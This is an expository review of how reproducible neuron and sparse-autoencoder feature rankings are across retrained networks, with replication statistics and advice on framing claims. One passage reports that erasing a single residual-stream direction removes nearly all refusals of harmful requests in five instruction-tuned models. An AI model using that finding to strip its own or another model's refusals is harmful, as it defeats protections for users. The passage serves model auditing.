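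An autoencoder has its own training seed, so one experiment is to retrain the autoencoder on a fixed network, which tests the autoencoder as a measuring tool. A separate experiment is to retrain the network itself and fit an autoencoder to each copy. Most published figures come from fixed networks.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. Across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

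A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional layers, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine of about 0.15. The shared features are therefore real matches, but the full list of features is not the only way to divide up the layer.

Later papers report very different shares of matching features, though all of them used a minimum cosine similarity of about 0.7. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two features as a match only if each was the other's best match, and found almost no agreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found much more agreement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested autoencoders with only 15 features.

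| Source | Network | Features per autoencoder | Share recovered in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several, some pruned | 8 times the model's width | 1.1–3.9% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |

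Autoencoder size explains some of the spread. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders on the same network agree less, which fits the 93% for a list of 15 features. Size does not explain the lowest figures, because Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders had 36 features per input dimension and agreed far better than those with eight per dimension. Shorter training may be the cause, since Paulo and Belrose and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that agreement improves with more training, although some instability remained even after 10 billion tokens.

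The share of features that reappear across runs also depends partly on the type of autoencoder. On the same GPT-2 layer, 52% of the features in a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. An older type, which penalises activity instead, reached 81%, but its reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritise consistency across runs and measure it by the average similarity of matched features.

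Unusually high agreement may also mean that the runs were not independent. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports retraining autoencoders for PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images and text, with a new seed and data order. In the second run, 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature at the same index in the first, and over 99.5% had their best match at that index. Independent runs would put matching features at unrelated positions among the 16,384, so these autoencoders almost certainly started from the same weights. The result therefore resembles fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint.

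### Why some features fail to recur

Features that fail to recur tend to matter less. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 10% of features reappeared in at most 5% of the other autoencoders. These unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more often to surface details such as word fragments. To allow for their lower activity, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

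Features that vary between training runs can still span the same subspace in each run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* shows this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders could recover the plane even when their features within it pointed in different directions.

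Similarly, the directions that best summarise the unstable GPT-2 features in one autoencoder summarise those in another almost as well. But their subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows the search very little. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise reports SVCCA scores of 0.73 and 0.94 between autoencoders that did not find the same individual features.

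A feature with a clear description may still not recur. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of words. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also have features with high-scoring descriptions.

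### Retraining the network as well

Autoencoder features can hardly agree better across two networks than across two autoencoders trained on the same network. If 42% of features match on a fixed network and 30% match after retraining it, retraining has removed about 29% of the achievable matches. The 70% of features left unmatched would therefore overstate the effect of retraining. A proper test would train at least two autoencoders on each of several networks and compare agreement within networks with agreement between them.

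*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, comes closest to this test. It compares nine Pythia-70M networks trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network's activations usually failed on another's. In every layer from the second block onward, it reconstructed them less accurately than guessing the average activation would. After the researcher rotated the second network's activations to line up with the first's, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance.

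This is reasonable evidence that a rotation can align much of the activity in these networks. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Unlike the hidden neurons of feed-forward layers, the stream has no nonlinearity to give it a privileged basis, so the result does not show that a rotation also relates those neurons.

It's weaker evidence that the networks have the same features. In the same post, random noise with the right average and covariance scored 94–98% on the same measure, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well even when its features don't correspond to anything in that activity.

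The post also reports that about 98% of features in one network have a cosine above 0.5 with some feature in another. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that the networks differ by a random rotation, because the best match for an unaligned feature would then have a cosine of only about 0.2. A shared starting point for the autoencoders might explain the match.

*Towards Universality* found that most autoencoder features were similar in a transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. Features can therefore recur across separately trained networks, but this comparison does not measure the effect of changing the seed.

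### Input features

All these comparisons depend on a method of aligning the networks. Input features don't need to be aligned, because the fifth word of a sentence is the same word in every run. If rankings of input words still disagree, the cause can't be permutation symmetry or poor matching.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, compared text classifiers trained with different random seeds, using ten seeds for most experiments. They report that 40–60% of the most important "interpretable units" differ between seeds. These units are input words, not neurons, so the figure doesn't estimate how much neuron rankings change.

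For each test text, they ranked the words by the attention each received and compared the top 20% across runs. In one example, two classifiers both gave the right answer with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Scores based on gradients were similarly unstable, as were those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.

If the 40–60% is an average Jaccard distance, the measure they used for these lists, the lists share about 57–75% of their words, compared with 20% for random lists. The rankings are clearly related, but a reader who saw the explanation from one run could easily be misled about another run.

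Averaging the weights throughout training made the runs more alike, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one case, it reduced the difference between their attention patterns by about 60%. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) also found that explanations of networks with the same architecture changed with the seed, data order and dropout rate. Explanations of support vector machines did not, presumably because their training problem has a single best solution.

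Rankings over a whole data set can be much more stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) ranks input features by SHAP, which divides each prediction among those features. On elite football data, the average Spearman correlation between seeds was 0.91 for a neural network and 0.99 for a random forest. Averaging over many matches probably removes some of the variation that Madhyastha and Jain found in single texts, although the models and data also differ.

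### What a shared direction leaves open

In comparisons of retrained networks, the coarsest units agree most. The arrangement of categories is largely the same across seeds, and so are some rankings of input features over a whole data set. Distances between individual images agree moderately in late layers. All of these look more stable than single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of neurons pass their test of universality, but the measures are too different to compare the percentages directly. Autoencoder features may also be more stable than neurons, but the evidence from fixed networks can't establish this.

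Findings about larger units are less specific than findings about neurons. Suppose two translation networks each have a direction for verb tense, carried almost entirely by one neuron in the first network and spread evenly over 500 neurons in the second. SVCCA could give the two directions a correlation of 1, but only the first network has a tense neuron to inspect.

A researcher can still edit the second network by erasing the whole direction, as Bau and colleagues did. The researcher must first locate the direction in that network, because its coordinates in the first network are useless without an alignment between the two. Erasing the direction also doesn't help an engineer who wants to prune neurons, since deleting a small set of them won't remove it.

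## What a claim about important units can rest on

Researchers use neuron rankings to support several kinds of claim, and most of these need more than one training run.

| Claim | Training runs needed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| These neurons matter in this checkpoint | One | The effect of removing them, on fresh inputs |
| Networks trained this way contain a neuron with this role | Several | Whether each run has a neuron that passes a fixed test for the role |
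| Importance is concentrated in a few neurons or in certain layers | Several | How the scores are distributed in each run |
| A measurable property predicts importance | Several | How the property relates to importance within each run |
| An edit, pruning mask or monitor built on one run will work on the next | Several | How well it works in runs that played no part in building it |

### Claims about one checkpoint

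A single network is enough to show that certain neurons matter in that network. The researcher ranks the neurons on some inputs, then removes the top ones and tests the network on fresh inputs of the same kind. The researcher compares the effect with that of removing random sets of the same size from the same layers. The result holds for that network, that kind of input and that method of removal.

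*Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a stricter procedure. The researchers searched seven instruction-tuned language models for small sets of attention heads that seemed sufficient for a task. Before the final test, they recorded each claim (for example, that at most three heads are enough), the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They then tested the claims on newly drawn prompts, with a stopping rule that accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and every confirmed set passed again on a separate sample of prompts. Researchers could use the same procedure for sets of neurons without a second training run.

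### Claims about a training recipe

To claim that networks trained in a certain way contain a neuron with a given role, a researcher needs a test for that role that can be applied to any training run. For example, a neuron could count as a parentheses detector if its F1 score is at least 0.5, and 13 of Bau and colleagues' 15 translation networks contain such a neuron. A claim that the detector also ranks high in importance needs a separate test.

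A claim that a few neurons account for most of the importance doesn't require matching neurons across runs. But noise in the scores can make a few neurons seem to dominate even if all of them matter equally. This happens in every run, so repeating the measurement in 20 runs wouldn't reveal the error. The researcher therefore has to score the top neurons again on fresh inputs in each run.

For a claim that some property predicts importance, the number of training runs matters more than the number of neurons. The 20 digit classifiers described earlier have 400 first-layer neurons in total, but the sample size for a claim about the training recipe is 20. Even a strong correlation across thousands of neurons in one network could be peculiar to that network.

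### Edits, pruning masks and monitors

"This edit will work on the next run" can mean that the same edit will work when applied to the same neuron numbers or weights. Permutation symmetry makes this very unlikely for independent runs. A pruning mask that keeps neurons 12, 40 and 57 of one network keeps three arbitrary neurons of another. The mask is more likely to work if both networks are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

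The claim can also mean that the method will work again when repeated on a retrained network. Suppose a developer builds a monitor that reads ten neurons and raises an alarm when their activity looks suspicious. After retraining, the developer has to find suitable neurons again, refit the monitor and check its accuracy. Only tests on several training runs can show how often this succeeds.

Sellam and colleagues give a statistical method for this situation, which they call a paired design. They apply an intervention to every network in a set of runs and compare each network with its own earlier version. In their example, they trained each of their 25 BERT models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, to weaken the models' associations between gender and occupation. They gave each model a gender bias score for every occupation, then measured its overall bias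 as the correlation between these scores and US statistics on each occupation's gender make-up.

Before the intervention, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Afterward it ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, and the average fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The ranges overlap, so someone who compared an untreated network with a treated network from another seed could have concluded that the intervention increased bias.

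The number of test items matters as well as the number of runs. Sellam and colleagues also compared this short intervention with training on the altered text from the beginning, and the average correlation was about 0.06 lower with training from the beginning. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between seeds, 0.053 when they allowed only for the limited sample of 60 occupations, and 0.13 when they allowed for both, so the apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

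These tests concern the average effect over runs, which can be clearly beneficial even if the intervention fails in some runs. Predicting the effect in the next run is harder. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the range that should contain the next run's effect is √(S + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval for the average, where S is the number of runs. With 25 runs, it is about five times as wide.

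### How much replication shows

Suppose that a share p of all the runs a recipe could produce would show a finding. The probability that S independent runs all show it is pˢ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05, because a unanimous result would be less likely than that for any smaller share. Solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/S)

| Runs, all showing the finding | Lower bound on the share of runs that show it |
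|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One run therefore shows little more than that the training recipe can produce the finding. Even if five runs all show it, it could still be absent from nearly half of all runs. For example, two of the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters had training problems. Someone who picked five of the ten at random would miss both 22% of the time and might conclude that training at this size is always stable.

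Exceptions lower the bound quickly. If the finding holds in nine of ten runs, the bound is 61%, and if it holds in eight, the bound is 49%. The bound is 64% for the parentheses detector, which was found in 13 of 15 networks.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent samples from the recipe named in the claim. Five fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint count as a single run for a claim about pretraining. Bau and colleagues' 15 networks learned to translate into five languages from different sets of sentences, so the 64% describes a mixture of recipes.
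- The researcher chose the test before seeing the runs that count. The similar layers of the head pairs in the five Stanford GPT-2 models fail this condition, because the pattern emerged only from looking at all five, so the 55% bound doesn't apply. If a researcher notices a pattern in one run and then finds it in four others, S is four and the bound is 47%.
- The test classifies each run correctly. This is doubtful when a result lies close to a threshold, and more inputs may be needed to settle it. More inputs don't increase S, however.
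- The researcher counts every run. Leaving out the two problem runs at 410 million parameters would be legitimate only if the claim is limited to runs that train smoothly.

The bound ignores background knowledge, so 5% for a single run may look too cautious. A researcher who initially considers every value of p equally likely would get a lower bound of 22% from one run, and finding similar neurons in other model families could justify a higher figure. These higher figures depend on assumptions that another researcher might reject, so a paper that uses them should state its assumptions.

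### Whether to study one network or many

The main reason to study the deployed network is that it is the only one its users encounter. *Same behavior, different mechanism* confirmed in five instruction-tuned models that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops almost all refusals of harmful requests. The models refused 65–91% of a set of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Confirming the claim took 120 to 200 test requests per model. Anyone who releases one of these models needs to know about this weakness, no matter how common it would be in retrained copies.

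Studying other runs could be misleading. If a dangerous mechanism arises in one run in a hundred and the deployed network happens to have it, a study of 20 other runs has an 82% chance of finding no sign of it. But findings from the deployed network alone may no longer hold when the developer trains a replacement.

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. Gurnee and colleagues argue that even if only some of them do, researchers should study those first because they are likely to be more fundamental. Explaining one neuron in detail takes a lot of manual work, and the explanation is more useful if it also applies to other networks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that researchers might eventually compile a "periodic table of neural circuits" to consult when they interpret a new model. If little recurs, they think developing automated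 methods that monitor higher-level representations would be more efficient.

Some evidence supports focusing on neurons that recur across seeds. The universal neurons in GPT-2 usually had clear interpretations, and stable autoencoder features mattered more than unstable ones. But a neuron may recur because its role is easy to learn from the training data, as with neurons that respond to a single letter. It is still unknown whether the most important neurons in a network are generally the ones that recur, so the claim that recurring neurons are "more fundamental" remains a hypothesis.

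Biderman and colleagues, who start from the training process, point out that when researchers average over seeds, they implicitly treat the differences between runs as noise that needs no explanation. An average can also describe a network that doesn't exist. The attention head that Rivière and Trott looked for was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and layer 4 in the rest, so the average location, layer 3.5, is wrong for every run.

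Differences between runs can also help explain behaviour. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers correlated particular attention patterns with how hundreds of small models handled unfamiliar inputs, a method that works only if the runs differ. For the Pythia models, Van der Wal and colleagues suggest looking for links between circuit formation and changes in weight statistics, but warn that the early changes may happen at such similar times in every run that comparing seeds would reveal little.

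"Which neurons does this network depend on?" and "which neurons does this training recipe tend to produce?" can have different correct answers, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears once it is clear which question is being asked. Biderman and colleagues give a similar example from data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Papers often confuse the question of what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained with the question of how each example contributed to this particular model, though both are reasonable to ask.

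The views do conflict over what to study first when the budget is limited. Suppose the highest-ranked neuron in a deployed model has no counterpart in four retrained copies. An auditor should examine it immediately, because the deployed model depends on it. Someone looking for general mechanisms would give it low priority. Someone studying training would want to know why only this run produced it, which requires saved checkpoints and probably more runs.

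Biderman and colleagues partly agree with Gurnee and colleagues. They argue that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs. If the neurons that take part in a mechanism change from run to run, they say, a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an implementation detail. This is a good objection to treating the claim as a theory of what training produces, but not to using the neuron in an audit of the one network that contains it.

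### When retraining costs too much

Each of Sellam and colleagues' BERT models took about four and a half days to pretrain on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. Twenty runs would take about 35,000 chip-hours, even though BERT is small by current standards. Researchers without that much compute can use runs that others have released.

| Released runs | Number of runs | What differs between runs | Lower bound if all runs agree |
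|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | Initial weights and data order | 89% |
| Stanford GPT-2, 124 and 355 million parameters | 5 at each size | Training seed | 55% at each size |
| PolyPythias, 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 at each size, including the original Pythia run | Initial weights and composition of the training batches | 74% at each size |

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained each of the Stanford models for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and saved 610 checkpoints per run. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists the runs by name, such as Alias and Battlestar, so researchers can specify which one they examined. A researcher should check in the training code whether the seed also changes the data order before attributing differences between these runs to their initial weights.

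Some of these runs may also be abnormal. When training uses 16-bit numbers, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor, which it lowers when values become too large to represent. Stanford CRFM found that this factor was noticeably lower in some runs than in others and took it as a possible sign of "structural flaws". With only five runs at each size, one or two flawed runs could strongly affect an estimate of how much neurons vary between runs.

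Another set of released runs separates initial weights from data order. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, a page documenting the Pythia models, lists six extra runs of the 160-million-parameter model. Three change only the data order and three change only the initial weights, and each otherwise uses the same seed as the original Pythia-160M.

Researchers can use these runs to test, without new training, whether the initial weights determine which neuron gets which role. Together with the independent PolyPythias runs of the same size, they also provide every type of pair needed to estimate the separate effects of initialisation and data order on a ranking. However, the pairs include only one shared set of initial weights and one shared data order, so the results might differ for others.

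Released runs don't test the researcher's own training recipe. None of the language models in the table has more than 410 million parameters. All the runs cover only pretraining, so they don't show how later instruction training affects neurons. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten models with seven billion parameters, but its checkpoints were not public when they wrote in 2025.

A second option is to retrain smaller versions of the model. Van der Wal and colleagues report encouraging results. The scores of their linear classifiers and two related measures followed similar curves during training at every model size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But curves that change rapidly early in training and then level off will correlate strongly even if the networks differ in detail. Also, none of these measures concerns single neurons.

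They also tried to predict the final accuracy of the ten largest models from the statistics of their weights. A statistical model divided each training history into five states, and they counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state. When they defined the states using the models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, the counts explained 96–97% of the variance in the largest models' accuracy. When they used the smallest models instead, the counts explained only 18%. Two of the ten runs account for most of the variance, so the high figures mainly show that the method can separate those two problem runs from the other eight. The prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would save little compute.

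Problems in larger models may not appear in smaller ones. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier in accuracy, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were. Neuron-level results can also change with size. For example, the share of universal neurons was more than three times as high in GPT-2 small as in GPT-2 medium.

The easiest option is to limit the claim to the network the researcher studied. This leaves open whether any other run would give the same result, but doesn't make the result less accurate. Testing several checkpoints from the end of the run can show whether the ranking depends on exactly when training stopped. These checkpoints can't replace new runs, because they share the same initial weights and most of the same training history.

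### An example of a finding

The following statement, based on invented results from one GPT-2 model, claims too much:

> GPT-2 depends on 20 critical neurons, most of them in its first layer. Any method for pruning GPT-2 should keep these neurons.

With measurements from the other four runs, a researcher could instead write:

In Alias, one of the five Stanford GPT-2 small models, we ranked the feed-forward neurons by ablation loss on half of our Wikipedia text. Removing the top 20 raised the loss on the other half by 0.90, compared with at most 0.05 for any of 100 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Fourteen of the 20 were in the first layer. We then ranked the neurons in the other four models, and in each of them more than half of the top 20 were also in the first layer. With 95% confidence, this is true of at least 47% of runs of this recipe. Only six of the 20 neurons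 in Alias had a match in the top 20 of all four other models, so a pruning mask has to be built separately for each model. We did not test other kinds of text, larger models or fine-tuned versions.
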